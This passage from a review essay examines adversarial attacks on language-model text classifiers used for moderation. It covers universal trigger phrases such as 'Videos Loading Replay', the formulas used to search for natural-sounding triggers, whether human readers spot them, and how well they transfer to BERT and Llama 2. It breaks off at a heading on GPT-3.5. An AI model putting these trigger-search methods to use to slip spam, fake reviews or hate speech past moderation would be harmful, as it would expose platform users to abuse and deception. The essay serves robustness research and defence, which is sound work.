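Prompt-based fine-tuning holds up better than conventional fine-tuning against a different kind of attack. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) attacked models by swapping words for near-synonyms or misspelling them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, one such attack left a conventionally fine-tuned RoBERTa model with 28.2% accuracy and a prompt-based one with 42.9%. Across three datasets and four attacks, the prompt-based models were on average about eight points more accurate under attack.

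Most of these models were trained on full training sets, but prompt-based models kept their robustness advantage with less data. On news topics, a prompt-based model needed only 5% of the examples to match the robustness of a conventional model trained on all of them. With 60 examples, the conventional model hardly learned the task. Prompt-based models were also more robust than conventional models with the same clean accuracy, so better learning does not fully explain the advantage.

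Raman and colleagues then looked for the cause by changing one part of the model at a time. A conventional RoBERTa classifier of the size they used has a new layer with 768 × 768 (about 590,000) random initial weights. Removing this layer and keeping only a small final one raised accuracy under attack on BoolQ from 28.2% to 37.4%. Training random weights seems to distort what the model learned during pretraining.

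When RoBERTa had no pre-training, the prompt-based version lost its lead over the conventional one, scoring 11.7% under attack against 14.8%. The benefit of prompt-based fine-tuning therefore depends on preserving a skill learned in pre-training. The meaning of the label words mattered little, since replacing them with names such as "jack" and "john" lowered accuracy under attack by less than one percentage point.

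These findings fit Xu and colleagues' explanation, even though the two studies rank the methods in opposite orders. Prompt-based fine-tuning preserves more of the pre-trained model. That should help against synonym substitution, since both words appeared in similar contexts during pre-training, but hurt when the attacker has searched the same pre-trained model for phrases that disrupt its predictions. Neither study tested both attacks on the same classifiers, so this reconciliation is a guess, but it gives developers a reason to test for substitutions and inserted phrases separately.

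The studies' findings on templates also differ. Raman and colleagues found that empty or random templates worked nearly as well as carefully written ones, whereas null templates made Xu and colleagues' classifiers much easier to fool. Raman and colleagues' larger training sets may explain the difference, since a model with enough examples can learn what the blank is for without relying on the template's wording.

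Some of the substitutions also changed the meaning of the text, so a classifier that changed its answer in those cases was not making a mistake. When Raman and colleagues showed BoolQ examples to graduate students, the students answered 85% of the originals correctly but only 74% of the altered versions.

### Full training sets against 64 examples per class

Nookala and colleagues directly compared full and few-shot training on six language-understanding tasks. One task was to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The others involved pairs of sentences, for example deciding whether two questions have the same meaning. The researchers trained ALBERT-xxlarge, a public model with 235 million weights, in five ways.

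The baseline was conventional fine-tuning on the full training set. Few-shot fine-tuning used the same method with 64 examples per class. LM-BFF, a prompt-based method, also used 64 examples per class. It places one labelled example from each class beside the text to be classified, repeats the prediction with different examples, and combines the results. PET (pattern-exploiting training) fine-tunes several models, each with its own template, and combines their predictions. iPET also uses unlabelled texts. Each generation of models labels some of them, and the next generation trains on these newly labelled texts along with the original examples. Nookala and colleagues ran three generations with up to 500 unlabelled texts.

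The attack examples came from AdvGLUE, a ready-made test that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Adversarial GLUE*. It contains 4,978 examples from 14 attack methods, including synonym swaps, misspellings, rewritten sentences and human-written examples. Automatic attacks often spoil the text, so Wang and colleagues kept only the generated examples that at least four out of five annotators still gave the original label, about 10% of the total generated.

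The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks. The relative drop is the loss of accuracy divided by the ordinary accuracy.

| Training method | Ordinary test | AdvGLUE | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, full data | 91.7% | 59.3% | 35% |
| LM-BFF | 81.4% | 51.3% | 37% |
| Conventional, few-shot | 66.2% | 50.9% | 23% |
| PET | 78.6% | 57.2% | 27% |
| iPET | 80.8% | 58.1% | 28% |

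The model trained on full data has the highest accuracy under attack, and the few-shot conventional model has the lowest. Yet the few-shot conventional model also has the smallest relative drop in accuracy. Nookala and colleagues rely on the relative drop because they want to know how far ordinary test results can mislead a developer. It answers that question, but it also makes a model that was poor to begin with look robust. On one task with two possible answers, the few-shot conventional model scored 56.9% on ordinary examples and 53.3% on adversarial ones. The relative drop is only 6% because the model was hardly better than random guessing before the attack.

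Measuring accuracy relative to chance gives a fairer comparison. Four of the tasks have two classes and two have three, so guessing would average about 44% if the classes were equally common. The fully trained model beats that by 47 points on ordinary text and 15 under attack, so it keeps 31% of its margin over chance. The few-shot conventional model keeps 30%, LM-BFF 19%, PET 37% and iPET 38%. By this rough measure, cutting the training set barely changed the robustness of conventional fine-tuning, though accuracy fell sharply. LM-BFF looks fragile on every measure.

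The way AdvGLUE was built probably makes full training look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues generated the automatic attacks against BERT and RoBERTa models trained on full training sets, and kept the examples that fooled all of them. A fully trained ALBERT model probably shares more of those models' mistakes than a few-shot model does.

AdvGLUE is also only indirect evidence about triggers, because it has no moderation tasks and no phrases from a trigger search. About a fifth of its examples add irrelevant text, such as a random web address or "and true is true" repeated five times, which is the closest it comes to a trigger like "Videos Loading Replay". Nookala and colleagues report their results by task instead of by type of attack, so they give no separate score for these examples.

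### From 16 to 256 examples per class

Nookala and colleagues also varied the number of training examples for LM-BFF on two tasks. In the second, the model classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither.

| Examples per class | Film reviews: ordinary | Film reviews: AdvGLUE | Relative drop | Sentence pairs: ordinary | Sentence pairs: AdvGLUE | Relative drop |
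|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 92.6% | 56.5% | 39% | 69.1% | 49.1% | 29% |
| 32 | 93.2% | 55.3% | 41% | 75.2% | 49.9% | 34% |
| 64 | 94.0% | 54.1% | 42% | 76.7% | 47.1% | 39% |
| 128 | 94.2% | 58.8% | 38% | 80.8% | 51.7% | 36% |
| 256 | 94.7% | 63.1% | 33% | 83.2% | 53.6% | 36% |

Up to 64 examples, more training data improved ordinary accuracy on both tasks but did not improve accuracy under attack. The slight drop in accuracy under attack on film reviews may be chance, since results at 16 examples had a standard deviation of five points between runs. From 64 to 256 examples, accuracy under attack rose by 9.0 points on film reviews and 6.5 on sentence pairs.

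More training data helps, but unevenly. On the sentence pairs, the relative drop was larger at 256 examples than at 16, contrary to Nookala and colleagues' statement that it shrinks slightly with more examples on both tasks. The conventional model trained on that task's full set of about 393,000 pairs scored 51.8% under attack, slightly below LM-BFF with 256 examples per class.

The choice of pre-trained model made a bigger difference than training-set size. With 64 examples per class, BERT-large scored 29.9% on the adversarial film reviews, while RoBERTa-large, which is similar in size, scored 58.8%. This 29-point gap is more than four times the gain from increasing the training set from 16 to 256 examples per class.

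Larger versions of ALBERT were also more accurate under attack. Increasing the model from 12 million to 235 million weights raised accuracy on adversarial film reviews from 34.2% to 54.1%, and on adversarial sentence pairs from 32.9% to 47.1%. But ordinary accuracy on sentence pairs rose more, so the gap between ordinary and adversarial accuracy widened from about 20 points to 30. Nookala and colleagues' claim that larger models close the gap holds only for film reviews.

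### Several templates and unlabelled posts

PET and iPET kept more of their accuracy than LM-BFF, and Nookala and colleagues attribute this to the combined templates and the unlabelled data. But PET and LM-BFF also differ in their templates, use of solved examples and length of training, any of which could have contributed. iPET also drew two separate samples of 64 examples per class, so it may have had twice as many labelled examples.

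Raman and colleagues tested the effect of multiple templates more cleanly by keeping the fine-tuning method the same and averaging the model's scores over one to four templates. Accuracy under a synonym attack rose from 35.9% with one template to 42.9% with four on BoolQ, and from 48.6% to 51.4% on news topics. Even with one template, the model was more robust than the conventional one in both cases, so the extra templates explain only part of the advantage.

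Averaging across templates is worth trying against triggers because the success of Xu and colleagues' phrases varied greatly from one template to another. If a phrase changes the answer with one template but fails with the others, averaging would correct the mistake. Averaging could fail if the same phrase changed the answer with most of the templates, which is possible when they all rely on the same pre-trained model.

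Platforms can easily collect unlabelled posts, but someone still has to select suitable ones. Self-labelling is risky in moderation because if one classifier wrongly passes a new kind of fake review, the next classifier trained on its labels could make the same mistake. PET also takes extra computing time, since a platform has to train several models and run them all on every post.

### Natural changes in data

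Classifiers also encounter unfamiliar text that no attacker designed, such as when a model trained on film reviews classifies reviews of other products. A small training set can help in such cases, because a model trained on few examples has had less chance to learn patterns specific to one dataset.

*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared how well models that were equally accurate on familiar data performed on data from another source. On average, prompt-based fine-tuning of BERT did better than conventional fine-tuning when there was little training data, but the advantage disappeared by about 130 examples on sentiment and about 1,000 on sentence pairs. For a two-class task, 130 examples is 65 per class, almost exactly what Xu and colleagues used for fake reviews and fake news. The advantage also did not appear in every test. When Liu and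 colleagues trained on one collection of sentence pairs and tested on another, prompting reduced the number of examples needed but did not improve robustness.

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested more than 350 models on 16 reading-comprehension datasets. Few-shot prompt-based models were more robust than other fine-tuned models with the same in-distribution accuracy. In-context learning, which doesn't change the model's weights, was more robust still. Increasing the training set from 16 to 1,024 examples made GPT models less robust.

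Xu and colleagues found the opposite with triggers, but the two studies measure robustness differently. Awadalla and colleagues ask whether a model does better on unfamiliar data than its accuracy on familiar data would predict. Their best fully fine-tuned model performed about as well as their best in-context model on unfamiliar data and more than ten points better on familiar data, so a developer could sensibly choose it even though it is less robust by this measure.

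A model fine-tuned on only a few examples can still rely on shortcuts. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 16 sentence pairs per class and tested whether it could tell if one sentence follows from another when the two share most of their words. For example, "The doctor advised the president" follows from "The president was advised by the doctor", but not from "The president advised the doctor". The model scored 98.7% where shared words suggested the right answer and 7.4% where they suggested the wrong one, because it answered "follows" almost every time. Since it was fine-tuned on only 48 pairs, it may have learned some of this shortcut in pre-training.

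On a task about everyday causes and effects, the result depended on the kind of shortcut. One kind is a word that gives away the answer even without the question. With 32 or fewer training examples, Kavumba and colleagues' models did about equally well with and without such words. With 100 examples, they scored 84.6% with the words and 80.0% without. More data can therefore teach a classifier a shortcut as well as the task. If a moderation team adds a thousand labelled posts from one spam campaign, the classifier might learn to recognise little beyond the phrases common in that campaign.

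### Low-rank fine-tuning and prompted models

Developers now often adapt a model without changing its original weights. The best-known method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains a small correction beside it:

$$W' = W + c\,BA$$

Here $c$ is a fixed scaling factor, and $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices. If $W$ is 1,024 by 1,024, it has about 1.05 million weights. With a width of 16, $B$ and $A$ together have 32,768, about 3% as many.

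LoRA leaves the public model's weights unchanged, so triggers found on that model might survive it especially well. Recent comparisons concern other attacks and disturbances, and they give no sign that LoRA is generally less robust than full fine-tuning. Awadalla and colleagues found the two methods equally robust to natural changes in data. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) reports that LoRA resisted a range of backdoor attacks better than full fine-tuning.

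In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) used LoRA and two similar methods to train models to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories, then tested them on questions with words swapped around. Accuracy fell steeply as the training set shrank, in some cases by more than half when there were fewer than 1,000 examples, or about 13 per category. Much of this drop may come from a failure to learn the task at all. With adversarial training, which exposes the model to deliberately difficult inputs, LoRA gained 23.6 points on clean questions and only 17 to 19 on noisy ones, while full fine-tuning gained about one point on either.

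Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, using a task close to moderation in which models decide whether a request to a chatbot is unsafe. They trained models with 400 million weights on 29,095 labelled requests, usually repeating each set-up 15 times. Full fine-tuning first appeared to beat LoRA by two to three points, but the difference disappeared for the model type on which they tuned both methods' learning rates in the same way (84.4% for LoRA and 84.1% for full fine-tuning). Without such tuning, a method can easily look weak because of a poor setting.

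They also compared adding a new classification layer with training the model to output its verdict as a word, a method that resembles prompt-based fine-tuning. Accuracy differed between the two methods by less than a point on ordinary requests and by just over a point on adversarial ones. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that the fine-tuning method matters less when training data is plentiful.

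However, training on plenty of data did not make the classifiers robust. The trained models scored between 54.5% and 69.6% on a mix of harmless requests and requests rewritten to disguise their purpose, where guessing would score 50%. Ministral 3 8B, a general-purpose model given instructions but not trained on the task, scored 77.7%. It also wrongly flagged only 2.6% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, while the trained models flagged between 27% and 66%. Every trained model beat Ministral on ordinary requests from the same source as the training data, though. Ministral is about twenty times larger than the trained models, so its advantage may come from its size as much as from the lack of fine-tuning.

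## Tests of how natural the triggers can be made

The trigger "Videos Loading Replay" at the top of a product review looks like text left over from a web page. The classifier may let the review through, but a shopper or a moderator may notice that the phrase is out of place. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, argue that an attack on a moderation classifier also has to get past human readers, because people are the targets of fake news, spam and hate speech. They hold that the altered text must keep its meaning and look as if a person wrote it.

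Some posts need to look human-written more than others. Stray words could ruin a fake review, which works only if shoppers believe it, but an insult still hurts with three odd words in front of it. Readers may also mistake a few page labels for a copying error and ignore them.

### Phrases from a text generator

The search that Wallace and colleagues introduced does not take grammar or meaning into account, and it tends to pick rare words. The words in one of their triggers appeared an average of 14 times each in the film-review training data, compared with 6,700 times for the words in ordinary reviews. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, searched only among phrases that a text generator could write.

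Their generator, a type of autoencoder trained on a billion words of text, turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. The attacker puts the phrase in front of a batch of reviews, measures the classifier's loss on the correct label, and adjusts the numbers to raise that loss:

$$n' = \Pi\left[\, n + \eta \, \nabla_{n} \mathcal{L} \,\right]$$

Here $n$ is the current list of numbers, $\nabla_n \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. If the new list is more than a distance of 10 from the starting list, $\Pi$ moves it back to that distance. Without this limit, the numbers could drift to values for which the generator writes gibberish.

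Song and colleagues ran 1,000 steps from each of 256 random starts and ranked the resulting phrases by $m_1 + 0.05\,m_2$, where lower is better. Here $m_1$ is the classifier's accuracy with the phrase added, and $m_2$ is the average loss per token under GPT-2. This loss is the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. A phrase that leaves accuracy at 10% with a GPT-2 loss of 8.8 scores 0.54. One that leaves accuracy at 12% with a loss of 6.8 scores 0.46, so it ranks higher even though it reduces accuracy slightly less.

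The table gives the accuracy of their film-review classifier, an older type of network trained on the full training set, after each attack.

| Words in trigger | Positive reviews, fluent | Positive reviews, older search | Negative reviews, fluent | Negative reviews, older search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 89.0% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 25.9% | 10.7% | 17.1% | 5.3% |
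| 8 | 27.0% | 15.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% |

The fluent phrases were weaker at every length but still lowered accuracy a lot. Choosing the most natural of them barely weakened the attack. If Song and colleagues had ranked the eight-word phrases by accuracy alone, accuracy would have fallen by less than one more point, but the average word would have been seven to nine times as unexpected by GPT-2's measure. Among the 256 candidate phrases for attacking negative reviews, they found almost no correlation between naturalness and success.

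Gradient-guided search found stronger triggers than random sampling when both excluded a list of sentiment words. The best of 256 random eight-word sequences left accuracy at 41.6% on positive reviews and 20.1% on negative ones. Random sampling nearly matched the gradient search for Arockiaraj and colleagues, but they allowed sentiment words.

Song and colleagues used both software and people to judge fluency. Two online grammar checkers found fewer errors in the fluent phrases, but the difference is tiny. For the film-review triggers, one checker's error rates of 12.5% and 15.6% of words correspond to four and five errors in 32 words.

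The human ratings are more informative. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site preferred the fluent phrase to the older kind in 78% of comparisons, and in 61% when both phrases were placed before ordinary text. When judging texts one at a time, they called 44% of those with fluent triggers natural, compared with 23% of those with older triggers and 83% of unaltered texts. If a platform removed everything such raters called unnatural, it would catch about half of the fluent triggers but also remove 14% of its ordinary posts. The raters earned one cent per task, so trained moderators might do better.

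### LinkPrompt's reward for predictable words

Song and colleagues needed access to the finished classifier. LinkPrompt, the method of Xu and Wang, needs only the public model and Wikipedia text, like the search that produced "Videos Loading Replay". It adds a reward for words that follow predictably from one another, and looks for the trigger $t$ that minimises

$$L(t) = L_{\text{adv}}(t) + \alpha \, L_{\text{sem}}(t)$$

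The attack term, $L_{\text{adv}}$, is the average log probability that the public model gives to the correct hidden word, as in the search by Xu and colleagues. The naturalness term is

$$L_{\text{sem}}(t) = -\frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=2}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

for a trigger of $n$ tokens. Suppose the model gives "Loading" a probability of 0.02 after "Videos", and "Replay" a probability of 0.10 after "Videos Loading". The average is 0.06, so the term is −0.06. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much this counts, and at zero the method reduces to the older search. The sum starts at the second token because nothing precedes the first. It also ignores the post, since no single phrase could fit the subject of every post.

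The reward for naturalness is small at low weights. The naturalness term cannot go below −1, the value it would reach if the model were certain of every word in the trigger. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a perfect phrase would gain 0.05, about as much as the attacker would gain by cutting the probability of the correct hidden word by a further 5% of its value. At $\alpha = 1$, the maximum reward would be equivalent to a cut of about 63%.

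RoBERTa is both the model under attack and the model that scores how predictable the words are. If its training made page labels predictable next to other page labels, as Xu and colleagues suspect, a string of menu items will score well. Many of the phrases that Xu and Wang publish look like this. They contain fewer stray symbols and broken words than the older triggers, but they still resemble web page headings and buttons more than sentences, so they would look strange in a hotel review.

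### The choice of weight

Xu and Wang report success rates above 70% for LinkPrompt, but these are each dataset's best result over several weights. They seem to have chosen the best weight using the test results, since they report test results for all the weights and mention no validation data separate from the training and test portions. Song and colleagues were more careful, searching for triggers on one portion of the data and measuring success on another.

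Picking the best result makes a method look good even if the weight has no effect. Each search starts from random words, so two runs can produce phrases of very different strength. If the average success rate is 60% at every weight, with a standard deviation of 10 points between results, the best of five will average about 72%.

The comparison with the older search has the same problem. For five-token phrases, Xu and Wang list one result without the naturalness term and five with it. If the term had no effect, one of those five would still be the best result on five of the six datasets on average, and on all six about a third of the time. When they tried the phrases on BERT, success on hate speech varied between 39% and 52% with no steady trend as the term's weight rose, which suggests a lot of chance variation.

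A high success rate can still be accurate for the phrase that achieved it, because each moderation test set has more than 8,000 posts. Selection mainly distorts estimates of how well an attacker's next phrase will work. A fairer test would choose the weight using some datasets and measure success on the others.

### ChatGPT as the judge of fluency

Xu and Wang measured naturalness in two ways. One was a similarity score that compares the post before and after they insert the trigger. An embedding model, which represents a text as a list of numbers, turns each version into a vector, and the score depends on the angle between them:

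$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\arccos(\cos\theta)}{\pi}$$

If the cosine of the angle is 0.9, the score is about 0.86. LinkPrompt triggers tended to score higher than older triggers at similar success rates. But the score depends on how much the trigger shifts the meaning of the whole post, so an absurd phrase could score well in a long enough post.

For the other measure, they made two versions of each post, one with an older trigger and one with a LinkPrompt trigger, and asked ChatGPT which was more natural, using 300 posts per dataset. ChatGPT chose the LinkPrompt version in 76% to 91% of hate-speech cases, depending on trigger length, and in 55% to 74% of fake-review cases. They give no figures for fake news. With 300 comparisons, 55% is barely distinguishable from chance.

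The version with the older trigger always came first in the question. Language models can favour an option because of its position, so Xu and Wang should have asked about each pair in both orders. Their comparison also can't show that either version would pass as ordinary writing, since ChatGPT had to choose one of them. Xu and Wang concede that people still find the triggers unnatural, though they report no human study. They attribute this to a trade-off between fluency and either universality or strength. Song and colleagues found little sign of a trade-off between fluency and strength, but all their candidates came from a generator that already wrote fairly fluent text.

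### Whether readers spot the insertion

Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, asked people to spot the triggers. The attack targeted a classifier used to warn consumers about unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service. A company might want to disguise such a clause, much as a seller might want to disguise a fake review. The researchers had access to the classifier and searched for phrases that made it classify unfair clauses as fair.

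The trigger search was run twice, once with every token allowed and once without word fragments and special symbols. An eight-token trigger at the start of a clause cut accuracy on unfair clauses from 80.1% to 12.8% with all tokens and to 13.9% with the restricted set. Across three trigger lengths and three positions, the restriction never raised accuracy under attack by more than six points.

Nineteen volunteers then saw four sentences at a time and tried to pick the altered one. They found triggers from the unrestricted search 19% faster and with 21% higher accuracy. When a trigger contained fragments or special symbols, more than 90% of answers were correct. Longer triggers were generally easier to find, and people were fastest when the trigger was in the middle of the sentence.

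Xu, Broda and colleagues also built a trigger without search, from the eight words most strongly associated with fair clauses in the training data. It lowered accuracy only to about 60%. People found it harder to spot than the unrestricted eight-token triggers but easier to spot than the triggers without fragments.

Nineteen people from the researchers' own circles are too few for precise figures. The task also made detection easier than it would be on a platform, because the volunteers knew they were looking for an inserted phrase. Several said that apparent misspellings stood out in a legal text, but the same misspellings might pass unnoticed among tweets. "Videos Loading Replay" contains only whole words, so a spell-checker would not catch it.

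Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 378 people and nine attacks that replace words in film and service reviews. The participants identified 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered. Half of the texts each person judged in this part had been altered, so random guessing would have caught about 50% of the altered ones.

How well a trigger fits the surrounding text seems to matter, as well as its grammar. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes a test in which people tried to pick out the one text in five that contained a backdoor trigger. People more easily spotted inserted sentences that clashed with the text's subject or style, and rewriting those sentences to suit the context partly hid them. When the trigger was the topic of the text, people did worse than chance. Spammers could also rewrite an adversarial trigger to suit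 each post, but then they could no longer paste the same phrase everywhere, and the rewritten trigger might not work.

### Triggers that change the correct label

Unlike a nonsense phrase, a fluent trigger can change a post's meaning by adding a claim or a sentiment. If this changes the correct label, a change in the classifier's prediction is not an error.

To make their triggers fluent, Arockiaraj and colleagues accepted only three-word phrases that matched common grammatical patterns, such as an adverb, an adjective and a noun, and subtracted a penalty for perplexity under GPT-2 from each phrase's score. It is 0.00005 times the perplexity, so a phrase with a perplexity of 2,000 loses only 0.1 points, and the penalty mainly rules out extremely odd phrases. The triggers cut accuracy on positive film reviews from 91% to 4%, and on negative ones from 89% to 12%. But they are still insults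 and compliments, and the study did not test them on people.

Excluding sentiment words from triggers helps, but the remaining words may still affect a review's tone. For example, one phrase that Song and colleagues used against positive reviews describes an accident, which could make a short review sound gloomier.

Song and colleagues' sentence-pair results are harder to defend, because the added phrase can change the correct answer. Suppose the first sentence of a pair says a man is playing a guitar and the second says a man is playing music, so the second follows from the first. If the attacker adds a phrase about a stabbing to the second sentence, it no longer follows, because the first never mentions a stabbing. Song and colleagues cut accuracy on such pairs to almost zero. They did nearly as well by picking the best of 256 fluent phrases without using the gradient, as one would expect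 if almost any new claim changes the correct answer.

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, attacked a fact-checking model that decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. The strongest triggers were negations, which can change the correct answer. For example, if the evidence supports a claim that a bridge opened in 1932, adding "never" turns it into a claim that the evidence refutes, so the model is right to change its answer.

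Adding a term to the search that favors triggers that keep the claim's meaning made the attack weaker. The fact-checker's F1 score, which combines two kinds of error and equals 1 for a perfect model, was 0.602 under the original attack and 0.763 with the added term. Some of the original attack's apparent strength had come from changing what the claims meant.

To make the result readable, Atanasova and colleagues had GPT-2 write new claims containing the trigger words. Annotators scored their quality and checked their labels. The claims kept their labels and made sense more often than those from earlier attacks. This method is more useful for spreading any misleading claim on a subject than for spreading a particular one.

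A trigger phrase can change the correct label of a moderation post in the same way. For example, a fluent phrase can turn a false report that a minister has resigned into a report that officials deny the resignation. The new report may be true, in which case "real" is the right answer. Similarly, a phrase placed before a tweet that calls for driving a religious group out of town can attribute the call to somebody else and condemn it. The tweet then reports abuse rather than being abusive, and "harmless" may be correct.

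The fake-news and fake-review labels that Xu and colleagues used would not reveal such changes, because they depend on where a text came from, not on what it says after the attacker edits it.

Abusive comments seem to keep their meaning after editing more often than sentiment texts do. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie et al., 2022) collected 1.5 million successful attacks from twelve methods, most of which replace words or characters, and had five crowd workers rate each of 5,581 altered texts. The workers' ratings matched the original label for about 81% of the abusive comments but only about half of the sentiment texts. Changing "amateurish" to "enthusiastic" reverses a short film review, but a long insult can lose a word and still be an insult. An inserted trigger deletes nothing, so abusive text should stay abusive at least as often, unless the trigger's own words change the message.

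Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave 28% of the altered reviews a different label from the original, but they also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the untouched reviews, so editing accounts for about 17 points of the disagreement. The share of examples whose meaning changes also varies widely between attack methods. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, conclude that researchers should discard up to 70% of the examples that attacks generate because their meaning has changed.

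Success rates would be more accurate if they counted only flipped predictions where the text's correct label stayed the same. On one of the abuse datasets in *TCAB*, the strongest attack succeeded on 83% of the posts it was tried on. If its examples kept their correct labels at that dataset's average rate of 80.7%, the corrected success rate would be about 67%.

The wording of the question can affect raters' answers too. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that people may call two sentences "similar" because they differ by only a few words, even when those words reverse the meaning. It recommends asking raters whether the change preserves the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and requiring an average rating of at least 4. For hate speech, *HateBench* (2025) describes a more specific check, in which annotators decide whether the altered post is still hateful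 and still targets the same group. A developer could ask raters both questions about every post that a trigger gets past the classifier.

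## Transfer tests on other models and other tasks

Trigger phrases found by searching RoBERTa-large are useful to an attacker only if they also work on the platform's classifier, and the attacker rarely knows which model the platform uses. Suppose a spammer thinks there is a 30% chance that a review site built its classifier on RoBERTa-large, and has a phrase that changes half of the labels such classifiers assign. If the phrase has no effect on other models, the spammer can expect to change 15% of labels. If it also changes a third of the labels assigned by classifiers built on other models, the spammer can expect to change about 38%.

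The spammer could instead prepare phrases for every popular public model, since a three-token search takes only about half an hour. But the spammer would have to post the same review many times to find out which phrase works. The gradient search is also impossible on a model whose developer keeps the weights private, so an attacker who relies on it needs phrases that transfer.

### From RoBERTa to BERT

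Xu and colleagues built few-shot prompt-based classifiers on BERT-large, an older public model from Google, and attacked them with the phrases they had found on RoBERTa-large. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent, averaged over four templates. As before, an attack counts as successful if any of three phrases changes the label.

| Trigger set | Fake reviews | Fake news | Hate speech | Six-dataset average, BERT | Six-dataset average, RoBERTa |
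|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-purpose, three tokens | 32.1 | 35.8 | 33.2 | 29.8 | 29.3 |
| Position-sensitive, three tokens | 28.1 | 46.3 | 48.0 | 38.7 | 36.0 |
| All-purpose, five tokens | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 48.4 |
| Position-sensitive, five tokens | 38.3 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 41.3 | 49.9 |

The three-token phrases, including "Videos Loading Replay", worked as well on BERT as on RoBERTa, but the five-token phrases were less effective on BERT. The longer all-purpose phrases beat the shorter ones by 19 points on RoBERTa but by less than four on BERT. A longer phrase lets the search exploit more of one model's peculiarities, and that part of the effect doesn't seem to transfer.

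Knowing where the template sits also mattered more on BERT, where the position-sensitive five-token phrases beat the all-purpose ones by eight points on average, compared with 1.5 points on RoBERTa. An outsider can't see the template, so the all-purpose rates of 37% to 38% on the three moderation tasks are more realistic.

The table has no row for random words because Xu and colleagues report that baseline only for RoBERTa, where five random words changed between 13% and 29% of correct answers on the three moderation tasks. If random words affected BERT classifiers to the same degree, the searched phrases would still be clearly more effective. But BERT may be more fragile. Nookala and colleagues found it much less accurate than RoBERTa on adversarial film reviews. The RoBERTa phrases were also more effective against BERT than against RoBERTa on short film reviews, where the position-sensitive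 three-token set had a success rate of 57.3% on BERT and 33.4% on RoBERTa. A phrase tuned to one model is unlikely to work better on another unless the other model is fragile in general, so some of the apparent transfer is probably just BERT's fragility.

A random-word baseline would also help test whether the triggers exploit stray web-page text in RoBERTa's training data. BERT's developers trained it on books and Wikipedia articles, while RoBERTa's developers added general web pages. If the triggers affect BERT much more than random words do, stray web-page text can't be the whole explanation.

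### LinkPrompt phrases on BERT

Xu and Wang also tried their phrases on BERT-large. At each phrase length, they tested five weights on LinkPrompt's reward for predictable words. The success rates in the LinkPrompt rows below are averages over all five weights, to avoid choosing the best weight after seeing the results.

| Phrase length and search | Fake reviews | Fake news | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
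| Three tokens, older search | 55.7% | 65.2% | 65.9% |
| Three tokens, LinkPrompt | 44.8% | 45.1% | 35.2% |
| Five tokens, older search | 50.5% | 46.7% | 39.5% |
| Five tokens, LinkPrompt | 56.6% | 55.1% | 43.9% |
| Seven tokens, older search | 60.2% | 53.9% | 46.2% |
| Seven tokens, LinkPrompt | 60.5% | 56.5% | 47.5% |

Xu and Wang conclude that LinkPrompt transfers better than the older search on most datasets, especially with longer phrases. On these three tasks, LinkPrompt led by four to eight points with five tokens and by less than three with seven. With three tokens, the older search led by 11 to 31 points. The older search did better with three tokens than with five on all three tasks, by 26 points on hate speech. I suspect much of this variation is luck in which phrase a search finds.

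Still, the phrases were less effective on BERT. On RoBERTa, at least one weight gave a success rate above 70% on every dataset, but on BERT no weight did so at any of the three lengths.

### Llama 2 with low-rank adapters

BERT and RoBERTa fill in masked words, whereas Llama 2, a public model from Meta, writes text one token at a time, so it is a harder test of transfer. Xu and Wang fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version using low-rank adaptation with a rank of eight. They told the model to replace a marker in the text with one of the label words, such as "real" or "fake", so that the whole text read naturally. Then they inserted LinkPrompt phrases, picked at random from those they had found on RoBERTa.

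A chart shows much higher success rates on Llama 2 for the triggers than for random words. This comparison makes the Llama 2 test more convincing than the BERT tests, even though Llama 2 has less in common with RoBERTa than BERT does. The choice between a hand-written and a null template made much less difference on Llama 2 than on BERT or RoBERTa.

The scoring rule counts an answer as correct if the right label appears among the first five tokens that Llama 2 writes. A phrase that makes the model write something other than a label therefore counts as a successful attack, even though the model has not called a hateful post harmless. A platform could send posts that get no label to a human reviewer. The random-word baseline doesn't remove this problem, because phrases that resemble web-page headings may be more likely than random words to make the model continue the page instead of giving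 a label.

The test also does not show whether low-rank adaptation preserves weaknesses in the public model, because the trigger phrases came from RoBERTa. Answering that would require searching for trigger phrases on Llama 2 itself and comparing low-rank with full fine-tuning.

### GPT-3.5 and flip rates near chance

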